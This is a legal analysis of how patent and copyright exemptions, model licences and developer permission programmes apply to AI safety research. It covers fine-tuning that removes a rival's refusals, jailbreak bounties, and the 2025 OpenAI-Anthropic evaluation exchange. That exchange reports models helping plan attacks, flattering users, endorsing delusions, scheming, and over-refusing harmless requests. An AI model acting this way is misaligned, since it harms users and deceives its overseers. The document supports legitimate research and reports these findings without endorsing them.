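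A single AI study can be research on one patented invention and research with another. Suppose a developer has patented a training method that it says makes a model's refusals hard to remove. A researcher who applies the method and then tries to remove the refusals is experimenting on that invention. The researcher is also running a transformer but learns almost nothing about transformers, so the study is research with the invention covered by Google's patent. A general exemption for research "on" a patented invention may therefore cover the use of the training method but not of the transformer.

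Countries disagree about whether to exempt research "with" an invention. In a WIPO survey for *Exceptions and Limitations to Patent Rights* (2013), 21 members said they considered both kinds of research, and 11 said they exempted only research "on" the invention. None said they exempted only research "with" it. These answers are governments' own accounts of their laws, not court rulings, and governments can interpret the same wording differently. Finland and Germany both exempt experiments "relating to the subject matter" of the invention, but Finland said it considers both kinds of research, while Germany said it exempts only research "on" the invention.

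### How US courts narrowed the defence

The US Patent Act has no general exemption for research. Judges created a defence in *Whittemore v. Cutter* (1813), where Justice Joseph Story wrote that Congress could not have meant to punish someone who built a patented machine merely for "philosophical experiments" or to find out whether it did what the patent described. FindLaw's *The Looming Crisis Over the Research Use Exemption To Patent Infringement* argues that "philosophical" then meant what "scientific" means now. On that reading, the original defence covered much of what a university laboratory does.

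Later courts read the experimental-use exemption more narrowly. In *Roche v. Bolar* (1984), Bolar wanted to sell a generic version of Roche's sleeping pill as soon as the patent expired, so it began the tests required for regulatory approval while the patent was still in force. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for US patent cases, held that these tests infringed the patent because they had "definite, cognizable, and not insubstantial commercial purposes", even if they were described as scientific inquiry.

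*Embrex v. Service Engineering* (2000) concerned a patented method of vaccinating chicks inside the egg. A competitor had tested its own injection machines and argued that the tests were exempt as experiments. The US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit rejected this defence because the competitor hoped to sell the machines. It limited the defence to acts done "for amusement, to satisfy idle curiosity, or for strictly philosophical inquiry".

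Until the Federal Circuit decided *Madey v. Duke University* in 2002, universities could hope that noncommercial research was exempt from patent infringement claims. The physicist John Madey had moved his laser laboratory from Stanford to Duke in 1989, and he personally owned two patents covering some of the equipment. Duke removed him as the laboratory's director in 1997, and he resigned the following year. Duke kept using the equipment, so Madey sued. The trial court ruled for Duke on most of the claims because Madey had not shown that its research was commercial.

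The appeals court reversed that part of the ruling. It held that Duke had to prove the defence. More importantly, it held that the defence fails whenever the use furthers the user's "legitimate business", with or without a profit, and that a university's business includes teaching and research. The court added that even projects with no commercial application raise a university's standing and "lure lucrative research grants, students and faculty". In a footnote, it observed that Duke also earned substantial revenue by licensing its own patents.

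Under this test, the more central research is to an institution, the less likely the defence is to protect it. Safety research is part of the business of a university with an AI safety centre, a non-profit evaluator, or a rival laboratory that tests models before release. Someone who fine-tunes Llama at home out of curiosity may still qualify. Cai concludes in *Madey v. Duke University* that the decision practically eliminated the defence for academic research.

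*Madey* also affects research that the defence once seemed to protect best. *Renting Space on the Shoulders of Giants* (2003), a *Yale Law Journal* comment on the case, calls it a typical experimental use to test whether a device works as claimed. A company that tests a rival's patented safeguard in this way does so as part of its business. *Madey* therefore makes the difference between research "on" and "with" an invention nearly irrelevant in the United States.

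State universities share their states' immunity from lawsuits, which private universities such as Duke do not have. The Supreme Court held in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999) that Congress had not validly removed this immunity for patent claims. A patent owner therefore generally cannot get damages from the University of California, but may be able to get a court order against the officials responsible.

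Under the other rule, if a contractor uses a patented invention for the federal government and with its authorisation or consent, the patent owner has to seek compensation from the United States instead of suing the contractor. A company that tests models under contract to a federal agency could rely on this. It is less clear whether a university with a federal grant could. In *Madey*, the Federal Circuit declined to rule out that a research grant could qualify, but it faulted the trial court for assuming that Duke's grant from the Office of Naval Research did.

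### Why the US exemption for drug approvals rarely helps

Congress responded to *Roche v. Bolar* within months by adding section 271(e)(1) to the Patent Act. It lets people use a patented invention solely for purposes reasonably related to preparing and submitting information under a federal law that regulates "drugs or veterinary biological products".

The Supreme Court has read those words broadly. In *Eli Lilly v. Medtronic* (1990), it extended them to medical devices, which the same statute regulates. A company seeking approval for software that reads X-rays could therefore have a good argument for running a patented method to collect its test data. A company testing whether a general chatbot will help with a cyberattack lacks that argument, even if an AI law requires it to report the result, because the AI law does not regulate drugs.

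The exemption may also not cover research tools. In *Proveris v. Innovasystems* (2008), it did not protect a company that made and sold a competing version of a patented device for measuring the spray from inhalers. Drug companies used such devices to prepare their applications for approval, but the exemption did not apply because the measuring device itself needed no approval. A model that a medical company uses only to grade its own product's answers looks more like the measuring device than the inhaler.

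### Britain and Germany

Section 60(5)(b) of the UK Patents Act 1977 exempts an act done "for experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the invention". A separate paragraph exempts private, non-commercial acts, but it is of little use to an organisation that publishes its work or sells a product.

*Monsanto v. Stauffer* (1985) is the leading British case on what counts as an experiment. Stauffer had run field trials of a weedkiller that Monsanto said fell within its patent. As WIPO summarises the ruling, trials are experiments if they are meant to discover something unknown, test a hypothesis, or find out whether something that works in some conditions will work in others. Trials are not experiments if they are meant to show a third party that a product works, or to collect information to satisfy a third party such as a regulator.

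A study of how many training examples it takes to break a patented safeguard easily meets that definition, but an audit that repeats a standard test to reassure a customer may not, even if it uses the same prompts. The definition therefore covers exploratory research more readily than the routine checks that regulators and customers often want.

The British exemption can cover research with a commercial aim, but seeking immediate income can defeat it. In *CoreValve v. Edwards* (2009), a company claimed the exemption for clinical trials of its artificial heart valves. The court refused because one purpose of the trials was to generate substantial revenue straight away. A rival laboratory that hopes to learn something useful for a future product passes this test. An evaluator whose client pays for each test is more likely to fail it, though it could argue that the client is paying for its findings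 and not for the patented invention.

British courts have said less about research "with" an invention. The UK government told WIPO that the Act does not require courts to consider the distinction. But an English court has required a "real and direct connection" between the experiment and the invention in the patent's claims, which research that merely uses an invention as a tool will often lack. The government consulted on the exemption in 2008 after several reports had called it unclear, but found no conclusive evidence that it was holding research back. The consultation took place long before anyone was fine-tuning language models, so it is weak evidence about AI.

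Section 11 no. 2 of the German Patent Act uses almost the same words, but Germany's highest civil court has read them more broadly. In *Klinische Versuche I* ("Clinical Trials I", 1995), the court allowed trials to find out whether interferon gamma, a patented protein used as a medicine, could treat further diseases. It allowed them because the trials produced new knowledge about the protein.

*Klinische Versuche II* (1997) went further by allowing a company to test its own version of erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, for a use that was already known. The company wanted the results for regulatory approval, as Bolar had, and meant to profit later. The court allowed the trials anyway because they answered open questions about the substance's effects and tolerability.

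The German court also limited the exemption, which does not cover tests unrelated to the invention's technical content, tests on a scale that research does not justify, or tests intended to disrupt the owner's sales. A rival's safety team can therefore fine-tune a model hundreds of times if it needs that many runs to measure a patented safeguard. The team could lose the exemption if it then kept the model running to serve customers, even if it described that use as an experiment.

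### The Unified Patent Court, Belgium and Switzerland

The Unified Patent Court hears patent cases for a group of EU countries that includes Germany, France and Belgium. Article 27(b) of its founding agreement exempts "acts done for experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the patented invention". The wording is nearly identical to that of Germany's exemption, but researchers cannot assume that the court will always follow the German interpretation. France told WIPO that its exemption does not cover commercially oriented acts, and the Dutch Supreme Court refused to exempt commercial clinical trials in 1995.

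Article 27(k) of the agreement also exempts from patent infringement acts that Articles 5 and 6 of the Software Directive allow, including observing and testing a program. If model weights are a program, a researcher who lawfully runs a downloaded model to observe how it works may have a defence even if the use does not count as experimental. Like the copyright rule, this defence probably does not cover fine-tuning.

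Belgium has the broadest exemption of the European countries in the comparison. Its law exempts acts "for scientific purposes on and/or with the subject matter" of the invention, according to WIPO. A Belgian university could therefore use a patented network design to study something else, such as whether a chatbot flatters its users.

Whether the broader Belgian exemption applies depends on how the owner obtained the patent, so a research team relying on the exemption needs to check which kind of patent it faces. The exemption applies most clearly to national Belgian patents. A unitary patent, which is a single patent for the countries taking part, follows Article 27 in Belgium as it does in the other countries. Most ordinary European patents that fall under the new court probably follow Article 27 too.

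Switzerland is outside the EU and the Unified Patent Court. Article 9 of its Patents Act permits research that aims "to obtain knowledge about the subject-matter of the invention including its uses", and specifically allows all scientific research concerning the invention. Studying a patented safeguard, including in a new setting, fits this exemption well. A separate rule lets researchers demand a licence to use a patented invention as a research tool, but it applies only to biotechnology, so AI researchers have no equivalent right.

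### Asia, Canada and Australia

Japan's exemption covers working a patented invention for "experimental or research purposes". The statute does not specify whether the research must be on the invention itself, but the prevailing view among Japanese scholars is that it must be, and must aim at technical progress. Testing how an invention functions and trying to improve it both qualify, but testing how well it would sell does not. In *Ono v. Kyoto Pharmaceutical* (1999), Japan's Supreme Court allowed a generic drug maker to run the trials it needed for approval while the patent was still in force, so a commercial motive does not rule out the exemption.

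South Korea exempts working a patented invention for research or experiment. In reply to a WIPO questionnaire, its government said the exemption covers both research on the invention and research that uses it as a tool, reasoning that the owner suffers no direct loss until someone markets a resulting product. The reply does not bind Korean courts, but it would help a researcher who needed a patented architecture to study something else.

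China's Patent Law exempts use solely for scientific research and experiments. The wording is similar to that in some other countries, but China appears to apply it differently. Guidance from the Beijing High People's Court limits the exemption to research on the patented technology itself and treats using the technology in other research as infringement. A Chinese university could also argue that its use is not for production or business purposes, because a patent owner can generally stop only uses that are.

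India's Patents Act lets anyone use a patented process "merely" for experiment or research, including teaching. It does not require the research to be about the invention, so research that uses the invention as a tool may also qualify. A patent owner could argue that "merely" excludes research by a company that also has a commercial aim. India also excludes algorithms and computer programs "per se" from patents, so a developer may find it harder to patent a model there.

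Canada relied for decades on court decisions such as *Micro Chemicals v. Smith Kline & French* (1971). In 2018, it amended its Patent Act to add section 55.3, which exempts experiments relating to the subject matter of a patent. The section lets the government make regulations on what courts should consider, including how to distinguish experiments from other acts, so a researcher cannot tell from the section alone whether work with a mixed purpose is exempt.

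Australia's 2012 exemption is more specific because it lists examples of experimental purposes, including determining an invention's properties, improving or modifying it, and testing whether the patent is valid. Measuring how a patented safeguard behaves after fine-tuning fits the first example. Australia later told WIPO that the provision had given researchers "certainty and clarity".

| Law | Main words or rule | Research with the invention | Does a commercial aim defeat it? |
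|---|---|---|---|
| US, case law | Amusement, idle curiosity or "strictly philosophical inquiry" | Almost never exempt | Yes, as does any link to the user's normal work |
| UK, section 60(5)(b) | "experimental purposes relating to the subject-matter of the invention" | Doubtful | No, but an immediate aim of substantial revenue can |
| Germany, section 11 no. 2 | Practically the same as the UK | Not exempt | No |
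| Unified Patent Court, Article 27(b) | Practically the same as the UK | Doubtful | National traditions differ |
| Belgium, national patents | "scientific purposes on and/or with the subject matter" | Exempt | Possibly, if it is the main aim |
| Switzerland, Article 9 | Research to obtain knowledge about the invention and its uses | Not exempt | The Act does not say so |
| Japan, Article 69(1) | "experimental or research purposes" | Probably not exempt | No |
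| South Korea, Article 96 | Working the invention for research or experiment | Exempt, according to the government | The Act does not say so |
| China, Article 75 | Use solely for scientific research and experiments | Not exempt under the Beijing guidance | No, according to the government |
| India, section 47(3) | "merely of experiment or research", including teaching | Arguably exempt | Unclear |
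| Canada, section 55.3 | Experiments relating to the subject matter of the patent | Doubtful | Unclear |
| Australia, section 119C | "experimental purposes relating to the subject matter of the invention" | Not exempt | Unclear for mixed aims |

### How far a country may go

The TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization, limits how broad a country's experimental-use exemption can be. Article 30 permits exceptions to patent rights if they are "limited", do not unreasonably conflict with the normal exploitation of the patent, and do not unreasonably prejudice the owner's legitimate interests, taking account of the interests of others.

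In 2000 a WTO panel applied Article 30 to two Canadian exceptions for generic drugs. It accepted the exception that let manufacturers run tests for regulatory approval but rejected the one that let them stockpile drugs before the patent expired. WIPO notes that the panel reached no clear conclusion about research exceptions.

An exemption for research on an invention should survive a WTO challenge fairly easily, since patent owners do not normally make their money by charging people to check whether the invention works. An exemption for research with an invention is easier to attack, because some inventions, such as laboratory instruments, are sold only to researchers. Google could still enforce a transformer patent against companies that sell chatbots even if every university used the design for free, so a country could defend an exemption for this kind of AI research more easily than one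 for using patented microscopes. Only governments can bring a WTO complaint, so an AI company would have to persuade one to act.

### A worked example: how durable are a rival's safeguards?

Suppose a company that sells a chatbot downloads a rival's open-weight model to find out whether its safeguards survive fine-tuning. The rival has patented a "refusal layer", a part of the network that checks each answer as the model generates it. An unrelated company has patented the model's basic architecture. The model's licence allows fine-tuning but expressly reserves all patent rights.

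The safety team tunes separate copies of the model on 10, 100 and 1,000 harmful examples. These copies refuse 95%, 71% and 12% of harmful requests, respectively, compared with 98% for the original model. The table covers the case where both patents are valid and in force in each country, and where running or tuning the model would infringe them without an exemption.

| Where the study takes place | Patent on the refusal layer | Patent on the architecture |
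|---|---|---|
| US | Infringes | Infringes |
| Germany | Exempt | Probably infringes |
| Belgium, national patents | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Belgium, unitary patents | Probably exempt | Probably infringes |
| Japan | Probably exempt | Probably infringes |

In the United States, the team does not qualify for the experimental-use exemption under *Madey* because safety research is part of its employer's business. A private university running the same study would not qualify either.

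The German team is studying how a patented component behaves under conditions its inventor may never have tried, much as in the clinical-trial cases. It can make the same argument in Japan. Its use of the architecture is harder to defend in both countries, because the team is using the architecture to study something else. The team could argue that the refusal layer works only as part of the whole network, so the experiment concerns both inventions. That argument is stronger if the study also measures how the network's design affects the result, for example by comparing which layers change most during tuning.

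Belgium's national exemption covers the architecture without any such argument if the study has a scientific purpose. A written research question and published results would help show that purpose.

Now suppose that the company wants the results in order to improve its own chatbot. The US answer stays the same, because the defence had already failed. Elsewhere, much depends on what the team does next:

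- It might use the failure rates to design a different safeguard. Germany would probably still exempt the tests on the refusal layer, since the court in *Klinische Versuche II* accepted research with a commercial goal. Japan probably would too, because improving on existing technology is one of the accepted aims. Belgium is less certain, as an owner could say that the main purpose was no longer scientific.
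- It might use the rival's model to write 100,000 training examples for its chatbot. The team would then be using both inventions as production tools. The German and Japanese exemptions would not cover this, and the Belgian one would be hard to invoke for what is now product development.
- It might build the refusal layer into its chatbot. That would infringe in all four countries, because an exemption for testing an invention does not extend to selling it.

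Renting a server in Germany would help an American team against US claims to a method, but it might not protect the team against claims to a system. In *NTP v. Research in Motion* (2005), the Federal Circuit held that every step of a patented method must take place in the United States for the method to be infringed there. The same decision treated a system as being used where people control it and benefit from it, even though part of that system was in Canada. A team in California that operated the German server could therefore still face a US claim over the system.

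## When research counts as non-commercial

After *Madey*, the lack of a commercial purpose rarely helps a researcher accused of infringing a US patent. However, some copyright exceptions and model licences apply only to non-commercial research. "Commercial" can describe who the researcher works for, who pays for the study, what the study is for, or what people later do with the results, and a study is often commercial in one of these senses but not another. For example, a university team may use a laboratory's funding to answer a question the team chose and publish the answer, which the laboratory then uses to improve a product.

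A team that tunes a model under an Apache or MIT licence can mostly ignore whether its research counts as non-commercial. The distinction matters when the licence is limited to research, or when the team needs a legal exception because it has no licence for what it wants to do.

### Research organisations in EU law

Article 3 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations mine text and data for scientific research, and it does not require the research to be non-commercial. A research organisation is a university, institute or other body whose primary goal is scientific research, or teaching that includes research. It must also be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in its research, or have a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. Civil-society groups can qualify on the same terms, according to DFN's *Infobrief Recht* (2025), a legal newsletter for German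 universities. Non-profit AI evaluators could therefore qualify if research is their main activity.

A body that meets these conditions still falls outside the definition if a company has a decisive influence over it and gets preferential access to its results. The directive's preamble describes decisive influence as control through a structural position, such as that of shareholder or member. Under the preamble, research organisations keep the exception when they work in public-private partnerships, and they may use a private partner's tools for the mining. A university can therefore take a laboratory's money and run its analysis on the laboratory's servers.

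A new university safety institute probably does not qualify if a laboratory pays for it, appoints three of its five directors and sees every paper two months before publication. If the laboratory appoints no directors, the institute probably qualifies, even if the laboratory still sees every paper two months early. The answer is less clear if a sponsor has no say in how the institute is run but can veto one project's methods and publications. The preamble's examples concern control of the organisation, which favours the researchers, but the Court of Justice has not ruled on this.

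### Kneschke v. LAION

The leading case on these rules concerns a dataset that both scientists and companies used. LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg, publishes a free list of links to 5.85 billion online images with their captions, and developers have used it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The list doesn't include the images themselves, but LAION had to download them to check that each matched its caption, as dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* explains. One of the downloaded images was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, who sued LAION.

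Under German law, a research body can also qualify by pursuing non-commercial purposes, a condition that is not on the directive's list. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court held that LAION met this condition because it had given its dataset away. The court looked only at the activity, not at how LAION was organised or funded. It did not matter that companies trained products on the dataset, or that some LAION members also worked at AI companies. Building the dataset counted as research because it was a step towards later findings, even though it produced none by itself.

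Kneschke also relied on a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder allegedly agreed to give a company early access to a smaller dataset in return for $5,000. The court did not decide whether that would be preferential access, because Kneschke also had to prove that the company had a decisive influence over LAION and had not done so.

The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court dismissed his appeal in December 2025. Its press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht, 2025), describes creating the dataset as a methodical and verifiable process that belongs to applied research. Companies' use of the dataset did not change this, again because no company had a decisive influence over LAION. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* adds that, in the court's view, an open release inevitably gives companies the same access as everyone else. A university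 safety team that publishes a method for removing refusals can use that reasoning if a company then builds on the method.

The appeal court also found that LAION could rely on the general mining exception, which is open to anyone. The stock agency's website had prohibited automated downloading, but only in ordinary prose, which the court held was not machine-readable by 2021 standards. LAION would therefore have won even if it had not been a research organisation. Research status may matter more for a team copying material today, since owners can write machine-readable reservations. heise online's *AI Training* points out that a reservation has no effect on the scientific exception.

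According to photoscala's *OLG-Urteil im Fall LAION* (2026), AG Bildkunst, a German group representing visual artists, objects that the ruling in effect abolishes the line between commercial and non-commercial mining. The group has a point, because a company can now benefit from copying that it might not have been allowed to do itself. But the ruling does not make that company a research organisation. Like the first ruling, it does not address training models on the dataset, as Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* notes.

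The ruling is not final. The Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026, according to a court notice reproduced in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026). On 9 September, Preiss (2026), in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*, described the court as "poised" to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice, including questions about the research exemption. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the German court's decision. If the court does refer the case, researchers will probably wait more than a year for an answer.

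### The UK's sole-purpose test

Section 29A of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The exception depends on the purpose of the study, so a company can qualify, and being a university is not enough. Because of the word "sole", a team that wants to publish a paper and also improve its employer's chatbot risks falling outside the exception, since the second purpose is commercial.

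The UK Intellectual Property Office's guidance repeats that the exception covers only non-commercial research, but doesn't explain how to treat a study with mixed aims. The preamble to the EU's 2001 copyright directive is more useful, and it remains relevant because Parliament wrote section 29A to fit that directive. The preamble says that the activity itself determines whether research is non-commercial, and that the establishment's structure and funding are "not the decisive factors". The Hamburg Regional Court relied on the same passage.

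English courts have been strict with companies that claim their research is non-commercial. In *Controller of HMSO v. Green Amps* (2007), a wind-energy company had used a student's login to obtain digital maps from Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency. The company relied on an older exception for non-commercial research, but the High Court rejected the defence because the company intended the work to have commercial value eventually, even though it was not yet selling anything based on the maps. A laboratory that calls its work "early-stage" would face the same difficulty.

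Afterwards, the team may not use the copy for another purpose or pass it on without the owner's permission. The Act does not restrict the findings in the same way. If a university discovers which weights in a model control its refusals, a company may read the paper and use the discovery.

### What licences mean by non-commercial

Creative Commons, a non-profit that writes standard copyright licences, offers several that prohibit commercial use. Cohere released its Aya Expanse models under one. Version 4.0 of these licences defines non-commercial as "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". Creative Commons says the definition depends on the use, not the user, so a company's use can qualify as non-commercial.

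"Primarily" is a much looser standard than the UK's "sole". A study can have a minor commercial benefit, such as attracting recruits to the laboratory, and still be non-commercial. This flexibility leads people to disagree about which purpose is the main one. In 2014 two courts in Cologne considered whether Deutschlandradio, a public broadcaster, could put a photograph on its website under an earlier Creative Commons licence. The lower court thought that non-commercial meant purely private use. The appeal court rejected that reading, but the broadcaster still lost because it had cropped out the photographer's name.

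Mistral's research licence is less ambiguous. It permits use solely for personal, scientific or academic research that is not "directly or indirectly connected" to commercial activities or business operations. It excludes use by a company's employees or contractors in their daily work, any testing meant to generate revenue, and distribution by a commercial entity, even for free. Under these terms, a laboratory's study does not become non-commercial just because the laboratory publishes all of it.

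### When a non-commercial user pays a contractor

A university often needs to pay a cloud company to run its experiments. *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018) suggests that the company's profit does not make the university's use commercial.

Great Minds, a non-profit publisher, released a mathematics curriculum under a Creative Commons licence for non-commercial use. School districts in New York paid FedEx to photocopy it. Great Minds accepted that the schools' own use was allowed, but argued that FedEx was copying for profit and needed a separate licence. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because FedEx was acting at the schools' direction, for a use the licence allowed. The schools could have had their own paid staff make the copies, and the licence did not stop them from using a contractor instead.

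The Ninth Circuit reached the same result in *Great Minds v. Office Depot* (2019), even though Office Depot had actively sought the schools' business. Together, the decisions give a university a good argument that it may rent a cloud company's processors to fine-tune a model under a similar licence.

The argument is weaker for a contractor that uses the model for its own purposes. FedEx copied what the schools gave it and returned the copies. An evaluation company that chooses the tests, keeps the tuned weights and reuses them for its next client is making its own use of the model, and would have to show that this use is non-commercial. The decisions also don't help a university that works for a company, because a contractor relies on its client's permission. The licence in both cases did not mention contractors, but a licence can exclude them, as Mistral's does for contractors that companies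 hire.

### Four studies

Four hypothetical teams each download a rival's open-weight model and search its weights for a hidden trigger, a phrase that makes the model misbehave. The first two columns of results apply if copyright protects the weights, they count as a kind of work the exception covers, and the team has lawful access. The other two apply if the model came under the licence named.

| Team | EU, Article 3 | UK, section 29A | Creative Commons non-commercial licence | Mistral research licence |
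|---|---|---|---|---|
| University team funded by a laboratory | Probably covered | Covered if the team has no commercial purpose | Probably allowed | Doubtful |
| Non-profit evaluator paid by the model's owner | Depends on its main activity | Doubtful | Doubtful | Probably not allowed |
| Company safety team that publishes everything | Not covered | Uncertain | Arguable | Not allowed |
| Company team that keeps the results for its product | Not covered | Not covered | Not allowed | Not allowed |

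None of these rules sets a share of company funding above which a university study becomes commercial. The terms of the sponsorship contract matter more. If a laboratory gives a grant and the university team chooses the research question, the team has a good case under both copyright exceptions and the Creative Commons licence. If the contract requires tests for the laboratory's next product, the UK exception probably doesn't apply, though Article 3 might, because the university is still a research organisation. Under Mistral's licence, even the grant is a problem, because an "indirect" connection to a business is enough.

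When a company pays a non-profit evaluator to test its model, the payment matters less for that model because the company can give permission. It matters more if the evaluator also downloads other companies' models for comparison. Article 3 probably covers an evaluator that mainly does research and puts its surplus back into that research. If the evaluator mainly sells audits, its non-profit status may not be enough, because a routine audit is not obviously scientific research. It is also unclear whether a client that provides 90% of the evaluator's income has a decisive influence over it, since the client has considerable informal power but is neither a shareholder nor a member. In the UK, and under the Creative Commons licence, the other developers could argue that the evaluator copied their models to earn a fee.

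An AI company that publishes its safety research usually has a weaker claim to be non-commercial than LAION, which also gave its work away. The Hamburg Regional Court noted that nobody had shown that LAION's dataset served a commercial offering of LAION's own, and an AI company could rarely say that about its safety research. Article 3 does not cover a company that sells a chatbot to earn returns for its shareholders, because such a company is not a research organisation. A company that has never made a profit could argue that it reinvests everything, but it would still have to show that its primary goal is research. The UK exception is less clear-cut. A team with no product role that publishes everything immediately, including results that embarrass its employer, could claim a purely scientific purpose. The rights owner would answer that the employer pays for the work because it helps the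 business.

When a company team keeps its results to itself, the employer, funding, purpose and later use are all commercial. Calling the work safety research does not make it non-commercial, because a safer chatbot is also a better product. In the EU, the team would have to rely on the general text and data mining exception.

A study can also change category. If a university team finishes its paper and a laboratory then asks for the copied model to build a detector, the paper does not retroactively become infringing. But under UK law, the team would infringe by giving the laboratory its copy without the model owner's permission, so the laboratory would need its own copy and its own legal basis for using it.

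## Getting permission from a rival developer

A company's safety team can study a rival's model if the rival agrees, even if the work fails every test for non-commercial research. The rival can waive its terms of service, authorise access to its computers, and license its own copyrights, trade secrets and patents. It cannot waive anyone else's rights, so a third party's patent or a cloud company's terms still apply.

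The table shows what each route to permission usually offers. The document the researcher actually signs can be more or less generous.

| Route | Who qualifies | Can safeguards be lifted? | Who controls publication? | What happens when access ends? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programme | Applicants the company selects | Not usually | The researcher, within the ordinary terms | New tests lose their permission |
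| Commissioned red teaming | Experts the company vets | Often, for the commissioned test | Usually the company | The duty of confidentiality continues |
| Bug bounty | Often anyone; sometimes by invitation | Only within the listed scope | The researcher, on the company's timetable, or the company under a confidentiality agreement | Past tests stay protected if the rules say so |
| Written consent for one study | Anyone the owner agrees to | If the consent says so | Depends on the agreement | Depends on the agreement |
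| Mutual evaluation | Developers with models to exchange | Partly, in the 2025 example | Each tester, after sharing its results | The filters come back |
| Appointed external evaluator | Qualified, independent organisations | Yes, under the EU code of practice | The evaluator, after a possible delay | Promises about past tests should continue |

### Access programmes, bug bounties and individual consent

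OpenAI has a network of outside red-teamers, whom it selects by application. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, OpenAI commissions the tests and decides which members to use, and some members may work only five to ten hours a year. Many of the projects are confidential. The network is a poor route for a rival with its own research question, because OpenAI chooses the questions. Researchers can also apply to a separate OpenAI programme on subjects such as safety and misuse. Being accepted onto such a programme, or receiving free API credits, does not by itself give anyone permission to bypass safeguards.

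Bug bounties pay outsiders for reporting flaws. OpenAI's general bounty invites good-faith hackers to report vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws, which leaves out much of what safety researchers study. Companies sometimes run special bounties for jailbreaks. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first vetted tester who found a single prompt that got past its safeguards on a whole set of biology questions. Testers had to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and their findings, so they could not freely publish the results.

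Anthropic's disclosure policy protects people who test its systems for the "sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability and who do no more than they need to prove it exists. Under the policy, the company supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to coordinate the timing, CyberScoop reports. These conditions do not suit a rival that wants to know whether a jailbreak works 5% or 50% of the time, because measuring that takes hundreds of attempts after the first success.

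Consent for one named study can fit the research much better. Carlini and colleagues obtained it before recovering the last layer of two OpenAI models. The consent should come from someone with authority to bind the company. A friendly message from an engineer at the rival is useful evidence of good faith, but the company could later deny that the engineer had authority to waive its terms.

### The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic

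In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. They used the public APIs, but each company relaxed some of the filters outside its models that would have interfered with the tests. They showed each other the results before publishing on 27 August.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, along with the same tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main test, a version of Claude played a user in long simulated conversations. Another copy scored the conversations, in nearly all cases without seeing which model it was judging.

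The researchers found no model "egregiously misaligned". OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as the Claude models or better overall, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with tasks such as planning a terrorist attack or making drugs, and a simple, direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered simulated users, and some models endorsed a user's apparent delusions after first pushing back. o3 refused harmless requests most often, in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.

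OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. When a user pressed them to break a developer's instructions, they followed those instructions better than any other model, but they were less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and gave more false answers. o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming.

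Both companies warned against exact comparisons, with good reason. OpenAI had collected its conflicting-instruction prompts by attacking specific models and then replayed them to the others, so Claude's success on them was partly to be expected. Anthropic's software was built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with its tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also could not use tests that depend on a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI could quote Claude's reasoning in its report. Neither report covered GPT-5, which OpenAI had released by the time the results came out.

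The agreement let each company test the other's models with fewer filters than an ordinary customer faces, but did not give it access to the weights. It also did not protect OpenAI's general access to Claude, which Anthropic withdrew after the tests and before publication, in the dispute over coding tools described earlier.

Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's safety work because they take so much organising. They thought publishing the test materials would let more people run such tests. Anthropic's later comparisons using Petri, its open-source auditing tool, fit that plan. In these, Anthropic tested rivals' models without the rivals testing its models in return.

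### HackerOne's safe harbour for AI research

In January 2026 the bug-reporting company HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised work.

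HackerOne's framework covers safety bypasses and unintended outputs as well as conventional security flaws, which fills a gap in the Justice Department's 2022 policy. Like that policy, it protects only good-faith work. HackerOne says the protection should apply by default, without requiring researchers to accept extra terms first. The developer should not decide alone whether someone acted in good faith, and it may not withdraw the protection retroactively. For a rival, the rule against retroactive withdrawal matters most, because the developer may become less tolerant after seeing unflattering results.

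Adopting the safe harbour does not change which systems a programme covers. If a developer lists its website but not its model, the safe harbour may not protect someone who tests the model. A rival would also have to show that it was testing in good faith, which would be difficult if it planned to train its own chatbot on the model's answers.

HackerOne's announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but that does not mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour. CyberScoop's report on the launch names no model developer that had adopted it, and OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to its request for comment. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for security research by default in new programmes, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme page, so a researcher can check for it before starting and save a copy of the page.

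The promise applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If a researcher tests that company's model through Amazon's cloud, the researcher is also using Amazon's computers under Amazon's terms. Amazon has made no such promise, so it could close the researcher's account or bring its own claim. The developer's promise to support the researcher might help in that dispute but would not end it.

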